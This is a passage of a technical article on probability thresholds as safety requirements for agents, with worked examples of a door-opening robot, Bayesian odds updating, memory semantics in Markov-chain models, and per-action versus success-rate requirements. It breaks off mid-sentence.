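# Probability thresholds as a requirement that an agent act only when it is probably safe

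## What it means to act only when probably safe

A probability threshold on action is a requirement that an agent perform an action only if, given what it has observed, the probability that the action is safe is at least some fixed number θ (theta). The agent may be a robot, a piece of software or a cash machine. Whoever writes the requirement usually has a particular harm in mind, such as a robot opening a door on somebody standing behind it, and sets θ close to 1, for example at 0.99 or 0.99999.

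The idea came out of a stricter one, that an agent should act on what it knows. From the 1980s on, researchers in distributed computing, the study of systems in which each part sees only some of what happens, analysed programs by asking what each part knows when it acts. AI planning researchers adopted this approach in knowledge-based programs, which contain instructions such as "if I know φ, do this, otherwise do that", where φ (phi) stands for any fact. Laverny and Lang (2005) pointed out that such a program cannot branch on a belief that is strong but possibly mistaken. Their example is a traveller who should keep asking for directions until he has a strong belief about the way to the railway station. Lang and Zanuttini (2015), in *Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs*, replaced the tests on knowledge with tests on probabilities.

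### The strict rule

The strict rule is "act only if you know that the action is safe", where "know" has a technical meaning that does not require a mind. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the standard definition. A run is one complete possible history of the system, and a point is a run together with a moment in it. The agent's local state at a point is all the information it has there, such as the record of its sensor readings so far. The agent knows a fact at a point if the fact holds at every point where the agent has the same local state. The actual point is one of these, so an agent can know only what is true.

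Moses applies the definition to the switch of a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, it knows that the lamp is dark. When it is on, it knows that the lamp is shining only if no possible run contains a burnt-out bulb. The switch computes nothing; the designer ascribes knowledge to it by looking at which histories are possible. The same events can therefore give an agent knowledge in one system but not in another. For example, Alice sends Bob a message, and it arrives one step later. If the network always delivers in one step, she knows at that moment that the message has arrived. If the network sometimes loses messages, she does not know this, even in a run where nothing goes wrong.

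A specification can impose the strict rule without mentioning knowledge. Suppose a bank requires only that a cash machine never pay a customer who lacks credit. Moses proves that the machine must then know that the customer has credit whenever it pays. Suppose it pays at some point without knowing this. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point with the same local state at which the customer has no credit. If the local state determines what the machine does, it pays there too, which violates the specification. In Moses's example, Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it must refuse her.

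### How a single possible error keeps the door shut

Suppose a robot is allowed to open a door only if the room behind it is empty. The room is occupied with probability 0.1, and its occupancy does not change. The robot can read its sensor any number of times. Each reading is "clear" with probability 0.95 if the room is empty and 0.10 if it is occupied. The readings are independent given the room's state.

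Suppose the robot has read the sensor six times and got "clear" every time. A run in which the room is occupied and all six readings are wrong has probability 0.1 × 0.1⁶, or one in ten million. Such a run is still possible, and it would give the robot exactly the record it has now, so the robot does not know that the room is empty. More readings make such a run less likely but never impossible, so under the strict rule this robot never opens the door.

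The size of the error rate makes no difference here. A sensor that wrongly reads "clear" once in a billion times keeps the door shut, just like one that does so once in ten. The direction of the error does matter, because if the sensor never read "clear" for an occupied room, a single clear reading would give knowledge, however often the sensor raised false alarms about empty rooms. Real sensors seldom have such a guarantee. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque describe a robot measuring its distance from a wall. A reading of 3.1 metres does not guarantee that the wall is 3.1 metres away, but it should raise the robot's degree of belief that it is, and the robot may need several readings before the measurement is reliable enough.

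### The weaker rule, worked through

The replacement rule changes only the test. The robot may open the door only if its probability that the room is empty, given its readings, is at least θ. Let θ be 0.99.

Bayes' rule gives that probability, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds. The odds of a fact are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before any reading the odds that the room is empty are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. Bayes' rule in its usual form gives

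P(empty | clear) = P(empty) × P(clear | empty) / P(clear)

and a matching line for "occupied". Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(clear), which is the awkward term, and leaves

odds of empty after the reading = odds before × P(clear | empty) / P(clear | occupied).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the reading. For a "clear" reading it is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so each one multiplies the odds by 9.5. For an "occupied" reading it is 0.05 / 0.90 = 1/18, so each one divides the odds by 18. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o).

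| Readings so far | Odds that the room is empty | Probability | May the robot open at θ = 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 0.9 | no |
| clear | 85.5 | 0.988 | no |
| clear, clear | 812.25 | 0.9988 | yes |
| clear, clear, occupied | 45.1 | 0.978 | no |
| clear, clear, occupied, clear | 428.7 | 0.998 | yes |

The threshold probability of 0.99 likewise converts to odds of 99, so the robot has to multiply its starting odds of 9 by at least 11. One clear reading multiplies them by 9.5, which is not quite enough, and two multiply them by about 90. The robot may open the door after two clear readings, although it never knows that the room is empty.

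Lang and Zanuttini give a similar example in which two of five doors have a tiger behind them, and the agent can listen at any of the first four. When the agent listens at a door with a tiger, it hears a roar half the time, and it never hears a roar at a door without one. After a roar, the agent therefore knows a tiger is there, while silence only lowers the probability. The program opens a door once the probability of a tiger behind it is at most 0.1. In their example run, the agent has heard a roar at door 3 and silence everywhere else it listened. A second silence at door 1 lowers the probability there to about 0.11, so the agent listens again. A third lowers it to about 0.06, and the agent opens the door.

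In robot planning, the same rule often takes the form of a bound on risk. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (2018), a paper on planning for agents that cannot see the full state of the world, counts an agent's belief as safe if the total probability it gives to unsafe states is below a bound δ, and requires every belief on the way to the goal to be safe. This is the threshold rule with θ = 1 − δ, except that a risk of exactly δ fails the planning test but passes a threshold test written with "at least". *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies robot programs in which any action or sensing result may be noisy and every test concerns the agent's own degrees of belief. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) compares the threshold to the legal standard of reasonable doubt, under which a judge may convict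 only on a very strong belief in guilt, and mentions the lower standard of English civil cases, the "balance of probabilities".

### What the change gives up and what it gains

The first loss is the guarantee that a robot following the rule will never cause an accident. If a million robots each stand at their own door, in about 812,000 cases the room is empty and the first two readings are clear, and in about 1,000 cases the room is occupied but the first two readings are still clear. The threshold rule allows all of these robots to open their doors, so about 1,000 of them open a door on a person without breaking the rule. An accident would prove a violation under the strict rule, but under the threshold rule it does not by itself, and the absence of an accident does not prove compliance. For example, a robot that opens after a single clear reading violates the rule at θ = 0.99 but still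 finds the room empty 98.8 per cent of the time. Judging compliance therefore requires reconstructing what the robot had observed when it acted and working out the probability from that.

An agent can also lose permission to act. If it remembers all its readings, it never loses knowledge of a fact that does not change, but its confidence in that fact can fall. In the fourth line of the table, the robot has lost its permission to open the door, although nothing in the room has changed. A requirement that tests the probability only once, some time before the door opens, is therefore weaker than one that tests it at the moment of opening.

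The third loss matters when requirements are written as lists. An agent that knows the room is empty and knows the floor is dry knows both together, but two claims can each pass a probability threshold while their conjunction fails it. If each claim has probability 0.992 and the two are independent, each passes at θ = 0.99, but the probability that both hold is about 0.984, which fails. If safety has several parts, the threshold should apply to all of them jointly.

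In return, the robot can do its job. The weaker rule also uses evidence that the strict rule ignores, because each clear reading raises the robot's probability that the room is empty, and a better sensor lets it reach the threshold in fewer readings. The cash machine with the broken connection could pay Alice a modest sum based on yesterday's balance, provided the bank accepts that the machine will occasionally pay someone who has since emptied the account. In a finite model that gives every run some positive probability, the strict rule is the special case where θ is exactly 1, since the robot's probability then reaches 1 only when no run with an occupied room fits its readings.

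### Whether high probability is a kind of knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether a strong belief, such as the robot's 0.9988 belief that the room is empty, should be called knowledge. Zamir and Moses describe strong belief as approximate knowledge, and *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (2026) attaches the threshold to the knowledge operator itself, written as K with a superscript θ.

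On one family of views, knowing something requires that its probability on one's evidence reach some level k below 1. Rothschild and Spectre (2017), in *At the threshold of knowledge*, explore what follows from this, and they are careful to treat the threshold as necessary and not as sufficient. They use a puzzle about a thousand fair coins in a row, which someone flips in order until one lands heads. The chance that the eighth coin never gets its turn is 1 − 1/2⁷, about 0.992; for the seventh it is about 0.984. With k at 0.99, one could know that the eighth coin will stay unflipped without being able to know the same of the seventh. Meeting the threshold does not settle the matter, however, because many people hold that the owner of a lottery ticket does not know that it has lost, however long the odds, until some news of the draw arrives. (The lottery also yields a paradox about thresholds,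 which bears on the choice of θ.)

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, stays closer to the definition used for the robot. On his account, we know a claim when it is true in every world that is possible for all we know, and its probability on our evidence is its prior probability conditioned on everything we know. Whatever we know therefore has probability 1, so a claim with probability 0.9988 is not known. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, build an account of knowledge from probability and evidence alone, and they mean it to cover what we learn about the future or about quantities we can measure only inexactly.

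In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Moss (2018) argues that a degree of belief, such as 0.4 confidence that it is raining, can be knowledge just as a full belief can. A degree of belief can also be justified without being knowledge. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, retells Moss's case of a rodeo where 60 per cent of the crowd climbed the fence to avoid paying. The statistics justify a confidence of 0.6 that Elwood, picked at random from the crowd, is one of them. On Moss's view, the organisers still do not know that he is 0.6 likely to have climbed it, because they cannot rule out that he is an exception. MacFarlane admires the book but objects that only truths can be known. If I now know that an unseen coin is 0.5 likely to have landed heads, I must therefore deny that I will come to know otherwise when I look at it, even though I would expect to find out by looking.

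The threshold rule doesn't require settling any of this, because it only compares a probability with θ. All these authors could agree that, in the model of the door, the probability after two clear readings is 0.9988, though they would disagree about whether to call the robot's state knowledge. It is therefore better to leave the word "know" out of the requirement. "The robot must know with probability 0.99 that the room is empty" could mean that the probability of an empty room must be at least 0.99, which two clear readings achieve. It could also mean that the probability that the robot knows the room is empty must be at least 0.99. Under the definition above, that probability is zero however many readings the robot takes, so the door again stays shut.

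The rodeo case still leaves a substantive worry. At θ = 0.9 the robot could open the door without reading its sensor, just because nine rooms in ten are empty. Someone who thinks it unfair to sue Elwood on the crowd's record may think this careless too, even if the arithmetic is right. A higher θ happens to remove the problem in this example, but a writer who wants the robot to check the particular room, whatever the statistics, should require that in a separate clause.

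## Modelling the agent and computing its probability of safety

Calculating the robot's 0.9988 took only a few lines of arithmetic, because the robot remembered every reading and was uncertain only about whether the room was empty. Checking a requirement takes more, because the model has to assign a single probability of safety to each situation the agent may get into, so that two people who start from the same model reach the same verdict. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015), a paper on automatic checking, uses the probabilistic interpreted system to do this. This is also the textbook construction, which Halpern (2017) develops in the chapter on multi-agent systems in *Reasoning about uncertainty*.

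### From runs to a probability

The model keeps the runs, points and local states of the strict rule and adds a state of the environment, which contains everything relevant that the agents' local states leave out, such as whether somebody is in the room. A global state consists of the environment's state and each agent's local state. A run r assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. The pair (r, m) is the point that run r reaches at time m.

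Write K(r, m) for the set of all points at which the agent has the same local state as at (r, m), so that it cannot distinguish them from (r, m). The strict rule needs only this set. A probability needs one more ingredient, the prior μ (mu), which assigns probabilities to sets of runs before the agent has observed anything. The agent's probability of a fact φ at (r, m) is then

P(φ) = μ(runs through K(r, m) on which φ holds at time m) / μ(runs through K(r, m)).

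The agent's probability that φ is true is calculated from all the histories that would have left it in its present local state. It is the share of their total prior probability that belongs to histories in which φ is true. For a threshold requirement, φ is "the action is safe".

If there are several agents, they share a prior, and each conditions it on its own local state. Two robots at the same door can therefore have different probabilities without either making a mistake, because their sensors gave different readings. The probabilistic interpreted system consists of the runs, a record of which basic facts hold at which points, and the probabilities that the formula gives each agent at each point.

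### The door as a Markov chain

A computer cannot take an infinite set of infinite runs as input, so van der Meyden and Patra generate the runs from a finite model, a partially observed Markov chain. Each state of the chain is labelled with the basic facts that hold in it. An initial distribution gives the probability that the system starts in each state, and transition probabilities give the chance of moving between states in one step. Each agent has an observation function, which specifies what the agent sees in each state.

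The same state always produces the same observation. The model can still represent a noisy sensor by including its reading in the state. Van der Meyden and Patra use this technique in one of their proofs, where each state pairs a hidden part with a symbol and the agent sees only the symbol.

For the door, a state is a pair of the room and the latest reading. To keep the two apart, call a reading of "occupied" an alarm. The room is empty or occupied and the latest reading is none, clear or alarm, which makes six states. The chain starts in (empty, none) with probability 0.9 and in (occupied, none) with probability 0.1. The room never changes, so the transitions only produce new readings:

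| Room | Next reading is clear | Next reading is an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| occupied | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The probability of a finite beginning of a run is the probability of its first state times the transition probabilities along the way. The probability that the room is empty and produces an alarm and then a clear reading is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.04275. This is the probability of the set of all runs that begin that way. A single infinite run has probability zero here, as a single infinite sequence of coin tosses does. By a theorem of Kolmogorov, the probabilities of finite beginnings extend consistently to more complicated sets of runs. The theorem is unnecessary if the system stops after a fixed number of steps. Zamir and Moses, for instance, work with a finite tree, in which every run has a positive probability.

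The beginnings with two readings have these prior probabilities, which add up to 1:

| Readings | Room empty | Room occupied |
|---|---|---|
| clear, clear | 0.81225 | 0.001 |
| clear, alarm | 0.04275 | 0.009 |
| alarm, clear | 0.04275 | 0.009 |
| alarm, alarm | 0.00225 | 0.081 |

Every probability that the robot can have at time 2 comes from adding cells of this table and dividing.

Writing the chain down also shows assumptions hidden in the arithmetic, such as that nobody enters or leaves. Suppose instead that before each reading an empty room becomes occupied with probability 0.01 and an occupied one becomes empty with probability 0.09, which keeps the overall rate of empty rooms at 0.9. Two clear readings now give a probability of 0.9978 instead of 0.9988. But older readings now count for less, and even an endless series of clear readings never raises the probability above about 0.9988.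 At θ = 0.999 this robot could never open the door, whereas three clear readings are enough if nobody enters or leaves.

Another assumption concerns how the observations come about. Van der Meyden's lecture *Knowledge and Probability* illustrates this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick a door, and the host opens another and shows you a goat. If he chose at random between the two remaining doors, the car is as likely to be behind your door as behind the other closed one. If he always opens a door with a goat, the car is behind the other closed door with probability 2/3. The probabilities differ, even though you see the same thing in both cases, because the runs that lead to it have different probabilities.

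Sensors raise the same problem. Suppose the robot's sensor software repeats the measurement once whenever the first attempt gives an alarm, and doesn't report that it did so. A reported "clear" then has probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 in an empty room and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 in an occupied one. It multiplies the odds that the room is empty by 5.25 instead of 9.5, so after one "clear" the probability that the room is empty is 0.979, where the original model gives 0.988.

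The construction requires a probability for every step. Some choices, such as whether a colleague walks in, may have no defensible probability, and these need separate treatment.

### What the agent remembers

The chain determines what the robot sees at each step, but not what it remembers of earlier observations. Van der Meyden and Patra build two systems from the same chain. Under perfect recall, the robot's local state at time m is the sequence of its observations from time 0 to m. Under clock semantics, it is only m and the current observation.

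Suppose that the robot gets an alarm and then a clear reading. With perfect recall, only the third row of the table fits its local state, so its probability that the room is empty is 0.04275 / (0.04275 + 0.009) = 0.826. Under clock semantics, the first row fits as well, because the robot no longer has the first reading. Its probability is then (0.81225 + 0.04275) / (0.81225 + 0.04275 + 0.001 + 0.009) = 0.855 / 0.865 = 0.988. The other cases work out in the same way:

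| Readings so far | Perfect recall | Clock semantics |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| alarm | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| clear, clear | 0.9988 | 0.988 |
| clear, alarm | 0.826 | 0.333 |
| alarm, clear | 0.826 | 0.988 |
| alarm, alarm | 0.027 | 0.333 |

The probability of 0.988 under clock semantics is correct. The room is empty in 98.8 per cent of the runs in which the second reading is clear, and a robot that has lost the first reading can't make a better estimate. The figure is an average over the histories that the robot can no longer tell apart, most of which began with a clear reading.

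Each semantics can permit an action that the other forbids. At θ = 0.99, the robot with perfect recall is allowed to open after two clear readings, while the robot with clock semantics is never allowed to open, because its probability of safety is 0.988 after a clear reading at any time. At θ = 0.98, the robot with clock semantics is allowed to open after an alarm and a clear reading, but the robot with perfect recall is not.

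The semantics should therefore match the device's actual memory. If the robot logs its readings and its program consults the log, perfect recall is right, and clock semantics would count the robot as compliant even if it ignored an alarm in the log. If the robot overwrites each reading with the next, clock semantics is right, because the robot is in the same local state after "alarm, clear" and "clear, clear" and so cannot follow a rule that treats them differently.

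Many devices fall between these two. A robot that keeps its last two readings fits clock semantics if the chain's states contain both readings and the observation function returns both. Another robot may store only its current odds that the room is empty and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each new reading. At any given time, all histories that lead to the same odds give the same probability that the room is empty, so this robot has exactly the same probability as one with a full log. If the room can change, the robot must also adjust the odds for the possible change before each multiplication.

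Updating the odds reading by reading, as in the table for the first door, relies on perfect recall. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* gives the general definition, which is that if an agent with perfect recall cannot distinguish two points now, it could not distinguish them one step earlier either. Such an agent considers fewer runs possible as time passes, and van der Meyden's lecture states the resulting proposition that its new probability is its old one conditioned on what it has just learned. Under clock semantics, runs that the agent had excluded can become possible again. After an alarm, the robot with clock semantics has odds of 0.5 that the room is empty. Multiplying by 9.5 for a clear reading gives 4.75, or a probability of 0.826, but its actual probability is 0.988.

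The agent's own program can also act as a memory. Suppose the robot with clock semantics can see whether the door is still closed, and its program opens the door at the first clear reading. If it reads "clear" at time 2 and the door is closed, the first reading must have been an alarm, since otherwise the door would already be open. Only the third row of the table fits this history, so the probability of safety is 0.826. This is below θ = 0.98, so the program breaks the requirement by opening the door now. A checker who left the program out of the chain would compute 0.988 and miss the violation.

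For this reason the model has to include how the agent behaves. Van der Meyden's lecture describes how to do this with protocols. An agent's protocol gives the probability of each action it may take in each of its local states, and the environment has its own protocol. The probability of moving to a particular next state is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of actions that lead to it.

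### Why the agent needs a clock

Both semantics make the system synchronous, meaning that the agent always knows the time, and any two points it cannot distinguish have the same time. A run can therefore pass through a given local state at most once, so counting runs gives the same result as counting points.

If the robot has no clock, counting runs and counting points can give different probabilities. Suppose that the robot takes exactly two readings and remembers only the latest, without knowing whether it was the first or the second, and that it sees "clear". A run with two clear readings passes through this local state twice. If every run counts once, the probability of an empty room is 0.89775 / 0.91675 = 0.979. If every point counts, the runs with two clear readings count double, and the probability is 1.71 / 1.73 = 0.988. At θ = 0.98 the robot may open the door if points are counted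 but not if runs are counted, even though both calculations make the same assumptions about the room, the sensor and the robot's program.

The Sleeping Beauty puzzle comes from the same ambiguity. An experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erases her memory of the first waking. The puzzle asks what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Counting runs gives 1/2 and counting wakings gives 1/3, and philosophers have defended both answers. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* examines what happens in asynchronous systems to a method he and Mark Tuttle suggested for synchronous ones, which gives each point the probability of its run. Zamir and Moses avoid the difficulty by considering only synchronous systems, as do van der Meyden and Patra. The writer of a requirement can usually avoid it too, by including a step counter in the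 agent's local state.

The formula for the agent's probability also divides by the prior probability of its local state, which must therefore be greater than zero. This always holds in a finite chain. The agent's local state at time m depends only on the first m steps, and any m-step history that can occur has positive probability because its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Every run that continues this history has the same local state at time m, so that state also has positive probability.

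The condition can fail when a sensor returns a real number, such as a distance in metres, because each exact value may have probability zero. Rounding the readings to a finite scale solves this. An observation that the model rules out altogether is a worse problem. If the designer assumed that the sensor always returns either "clear" or an alarm, and it returns an error code, no run in the model passes through the robot's local state. The probability of safety is then undefined, so the inequality can't be evaluated. A requirement should state that the agent doesn't act in such a case.

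### The agent knows its own probability

An agent in one of these systems always knows its own probability of any fact. All points in K(r, m) share one local state, so the formula conditions on the same set of runs at each of them and gives the same probability. If the robot's probability that the room is empty is 0.826 at the actual point, it is 0.826 at every point the robot cannot distinguish from it. By the definition of knowledge, the robot then knows that its probability is 0.826, although it does not know whether the room is empty.

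This means an agent can always follow the threshold rule. Whether the room is empty is a fact about the environment and may be hidden from the robot, but whether the probability that it is empty reaches θ depends only on the robot's local state. The robot therefore always knows whether the threshold is met, so the rule doesn't need to require that knowledge separately. As with the bedside lamp, this knowledge does not imply that the robot computes anything. The designer can work out the probabilities in advance and give the robot a list of the records that permit it to open.

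The result depends on a particular reading of "probability". In an example from Van der Meyden's lecture, Alice tosses a coin and Bob does not see how it lands. One intuition is that Bob's probability of heads is already either 0 or 1, and he does not know which. Another is that it is 1/2, and he knows that it is. Conditioning on Bob's local state gives 1/2. A modeller can represent either intuition, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* has a section on systems in which an agent's probabilities can differ even when its local state is the same.

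A requirement has to use this second reading. On the first, the probability that the room is empty would be 1 if it is empty and 0 if it isn't, so "open only if the probability is at least 0.99" would mean "open only if the room is empty". By the argument about the cash machine, the robot would then have to know that the room is empty, and so it would not open the door.

### Knowledge and probability 1

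An agent that knows a fact gives it probability 1. If the fact holds at every point in K(r, m), it holds on every run counted in the formula, so the fraction is 1.

Probability 1 implies knowledge for some facts but not for all. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that it does, under both perfect recall and clock semantics, for a class of formulas whose truth at a point depends only on the run up to that point. "The room is empty now" is an example. Suppose the robot gives it probability 1 without knowing it. Then somebody is in the room at some point where the robot has the same local state. Every run that shares the history up to that point also has somebody in the room at that time, and these runs together have positive probability. So the robot would give the room being empty a probability below 1, a contradiction.

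The class includes some claims about the future, such as "whatever happens from here, the room will be empty at the next step". Such a claim is about all possible continuations, so its truth does not depend on which one occurs.

The implication fails for some claims about what will eventually happen on the actual run. In van der Meyden and Patra's example, a chain begins in a state s where a fact q is true. At each step it may stay in s or move to a state where q is false. The claim "eventually not q" fails only on the run that stays in s for ever, and that run has probability zero. If the chance of staying is 1/2 at each step, the chance of still being in s after n steps is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero. The agent therefore gives "eventually not q" probability 1. But no single step rules out that run, so it remains possible, and the agent does not know that q will ever become false. This holds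 whatever the agent can observe.

In the door example, let q be "somebody is in the room", and suppose that the person may leave at any step. The robot can assign probability 1 to the room being empty at some time and still not know that it will be.

For most safety conditions, a threshold of exactly 1 is equivalent to the strict rule, even in a model with infinite runs. The argument for "the room is empty now" also works for "the room will be empty for the next ten steps", because any possible history that is ten steps longer still has positive probability. It works for "nobody will ever get hurt" as well, since an injury happens at some definite step, and the history up to that step has positive probability. The threshold and the strict rule differ for conditions that require something to happen but set no deadline, such as "the door will eventually close". Adding a deadline removes the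 difference.

Some authors treat knowledge and probability 1 as the same by design. For example, in his talk *Model Checking Uncertainty about Probability*, van Eijck (2013) equates "the agent knows φ" with "the agent assigns probability 1 to φ". The counterexample requires a possibility with probability zero, which his models exclude because they have finitely many worlds, each with a positive weight.

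### Putting both notions into one language

Stating such relations requires a formal language that contains both knowledge and probability. Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, provided one by adding knowledge operators to a logic of probability they had developed with Nimrod Megiddo. Formulas in this language can compare weighted sums of probabilities with a number, so a threshold is among the simplest things it can express. For models in which every set has a probability, the usual axioms for knowledge and probability are enough to derive every valid formula. Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder (2019), in *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability*, extended the language to statements about all or some individuals.

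Van der Meyden and Patra also allow products of probabilities and comparisons between different times. One use is to define secrecy. A system keeps a password secret if an eavesdropper's probability for each possible password is the same after watching an exchange as before. It isn't enough that he doesn't know the password, because some passwords are far more common than others and he may already have a good guess.

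They also show that under clock semantics a threshold on the agent's probability reduces to a comparison of prior probabilities, with no division. The agent's probability of φ is at least θ when it sees o at time m exactly if

μ(the agent sees o at time m, and φ holds) ≥ θ × μ(the agent sees o at time m).

For the door at time 2, o is "clear" and the left side is 0.855. At θ = 0.99 the right side is 0.99 × 0.865 = 0.856, so the inequality fails by about 0.001 and the robot must not open the door. A reviewer can check the requirement in this form by hand from the table of priors.

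Logicians were still extending such languages in 2026. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* adds an operator for being confident of a value, such as which disease a patient has, and requires its threshold to be above 1/2 so that two different values can never both pass. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, in *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic*, also cover the effects of actions, and their language distinguishes "the probability that A knows that p is at least 0.7" from "A's probability of p is at least 0.7". The English phrase "know with probability 0.99" can have either kind of meaning.

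## Requiring confidence at each action or success over all actions

A requirement such as "the robot shall open doors safely 99 per cent of the time" has at least three readings. It could mean that whenever the robot opens a door, it must be 99 per cent sure that it is safe to do so, that 99 per cent of its openings must be safe, or that 99 per cent of its working days must pass without an unsafe opening. A robot can satisfy one of these and violate another, so the writer has to choose one and state it precisely.

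### Three requirements as formulas

Let ℓ be the agent's local state when it acts, and let μ be the prior, as before. The three readings become:

- the per-action requirement: μ(the action is safe | ℓ) ≥ θ for every local state ℓ in which the agent ever performs the action;
- the success-rate requirement: μ(the action is safe when the agent performs it | the agent performs it) ≥ θ;
- the whole-run requirement: μ(the agent performs no unsafe action at any time) ≥ θ.

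The per-action requirement is the threshold rule discussed so far. It imposes one inequality for each local state in which the agent acts, whereas the success-rate and whole-run requirements each impose a single inequality on the whole system.

Suppose the robot at the door, with the same unchanging room and the same sensor as before, takes exactly two readings, remembers both, and then decides once whether to open. The prior probabilities of the four pairs of readings then give these results for four possible programs:

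| When the robot opens the door | Lowest probability of safety at which it opens | Success rate when acting | Share of runs without an unsafe opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| only after two clear readings | 0.9988 | 0.9988 | 0.999 |
| whenever the second reading is clear | 0.826 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| unless both readings are alarms | 0.826 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| only after two alarms | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.919 |

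At θ = 0.98, the program that opens only after two clear readings satisfies all three requirements. The program that uses only the second reading violates the per-action requirement, because it also opens after an alarm followed by a clear reading, when the probability of safety is 0.826. Its success rate is still 0.988, because most of its openings follow two clear readings. The program that opens unless both readings are alarms satisfies only the whole-run requirement.

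The last program is absurd, since it opens the door exactly when somebody is probably behind it. Yet it would satisfy a whole-run requirement at θ = 0.9, because it opens the door in only 8 per cent of runs. If the agent acts at most once in a run,

share of runs without an unsafe action = 1 − acting rate × (1 − success rate).

If an agent takes an action at most once per run, the share of runs without an unsafe action is never below the action's success rate. The success-rate requirement therefore implies the whole-run requirement at the same θ. This implication fails for agents that act many times in a run, because the risks add up.

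An agent that never acts satisfies both the per-action and the whole-run requirements. Its success rate is undefined, because the formula divides by the probability that it acts. A writer who wants a success-rate requirement to allow such an agent should therefore state this explicitly.

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a well-known whole-run requirement from distributed computing. Several processes start with a 0 or a 1, exchange messages over unreliable links for R rounds, and then each choose 0 or 1. If any process starts with 0, all must choose 0, and if all start with 1 and every message arrives, all must choose 1. They must also all choose the same value. No deterministic program can guarantee all of this, so Varghese and Lynch relaxed the last condition to require only that the probability of disagreement stay below some ε.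 In their algorithm, one process draws a random number from 1 to R and sends it along with its messages. The processes keep track of how much they know about each other's starting values, and they can disagree only if the random number equals one particular value, which has probability 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with R rounds can guarantee a lower probability of disagreement.

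In this problem an adversary decides which messages get lost, and only the random draws have probabilities. A process that has just sent a message therefore cannot assign a probability to its arrival. A per-action requirement would need that probability, but the whole-run requirement can instead limit the probability of disagreement for each choice the adversary might make. Zamir and Moses similarly fix in advance all choices that have no probabilities, then analyse the resulting system, in which everything not yet fixed has a probability.

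### A protocol that fires after a warning

The success-rate and per-action requirements are easy to confuse, and most of the proven results about how they relate come from Zamir and Moses. They begin with an example in which Alice and Bob should fire at the same moment. The network loses each message independently with probability 0.1 and delivers the rest in the round they were sent. Alice starts with a signal that is "go" with probability 0.5. If it is not "go", neither of them may ever fire. If it is "go", they should try to fire together, and the probability that both fire, given that Alice fires, must be at least 0.95. This is a success-rate requirement on Alice's firing, where her action counts as safe if Bob fires at the same moment.

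In the protocol, if Alice's signal is "go", she sends Bob two messages in the first round and fires in the third round whatever happens. Bob fires in the third round if at least one of her messages reaches him. In the second round, he replies "Yes" or "No" to tell her whether he will fire. Any of these messages can get lost.

Bob misses both messages with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the success rate is 0.99 and the protocol satisfies the requirement. When Alice fires, she is in one of three local states:

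| What Alice hears from Bob | Share of the runs in which she fires | Her probability that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

Silence does not change Alice's probability that Bob will fire, because the network loses a "Yes" as often as a "No". Her probability is therefore at least 0.95 in 99.1% of the runs in which she fires. In the other 0.9%, she fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. The protocol therefore violates the per-action requirement but comfortably satisfies the success-rate requirement.

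Alice can raise the success rate by holding her fire after a "No". Of the runs with a "go" signal, she then fires in 0.991 and both fire in 0.99, so the success rate rises to 0.99 / 0.991 = 0.99899. This loses no successful runs, since Bob does not fire after sending a "No". The protocol now also satisfies the per-action requirement, because whenever Alice fires, her probability that Bob fires too is at least 0.99.

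If Alice also held her fire when she heard nothing from Bob, her success rate would be 1, but Bob would sometimes fire alone. Whenever he fires, he has sent a "Yes", and Alice would now fire only if it arrived, so his probability that she is firing would fall from 1 to 0.9. A requirement on Alice's action does not limit Bob's risk. If firing alone is dangerous for either of them, each needs a separate requirement.

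### The success rate is the average probability

Alice's success rate is related to her probabilities in a simple way. Weighting each probability in the table by the share of runs in which she has it gives

0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99,

which is the success rate. The main theorem of Zamir and Moses is that this holds in general. The success rate equals the agent's expected probability of safety when it acts, provided that the agent acts at most once in a run and that safety is independent of the action given the agent's local state.

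The first condition is there because safety can change during a run. "The room is empty" may be true at noon and false an hour later, so "the action was safe" is a fact about a run only if the run contains one such action. Suppose in half of all runs the robot opens the door once, with somebody behind it, and in the other half it opens the door nine times, always safely. Nine in ten openings are safe, but half the runs contain an unsafe one, so it is unclear whether the success rate should be 90% or 50%.

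The remedy is to number the actions or attach their times, so that "the first opening" and "the second opening" are different actions. Each then happens at most once in a run and has its own success rate. In the example, the first opening has a success rate of 0.5 and the later ones have a rate of 1, so only the first is risky.

The proof sorts the runs in which the agent acts by the local state ℓ in which it does so. Since it acts only once in each of these runs, every run belongs to exactly one group. The law of total probability then gives

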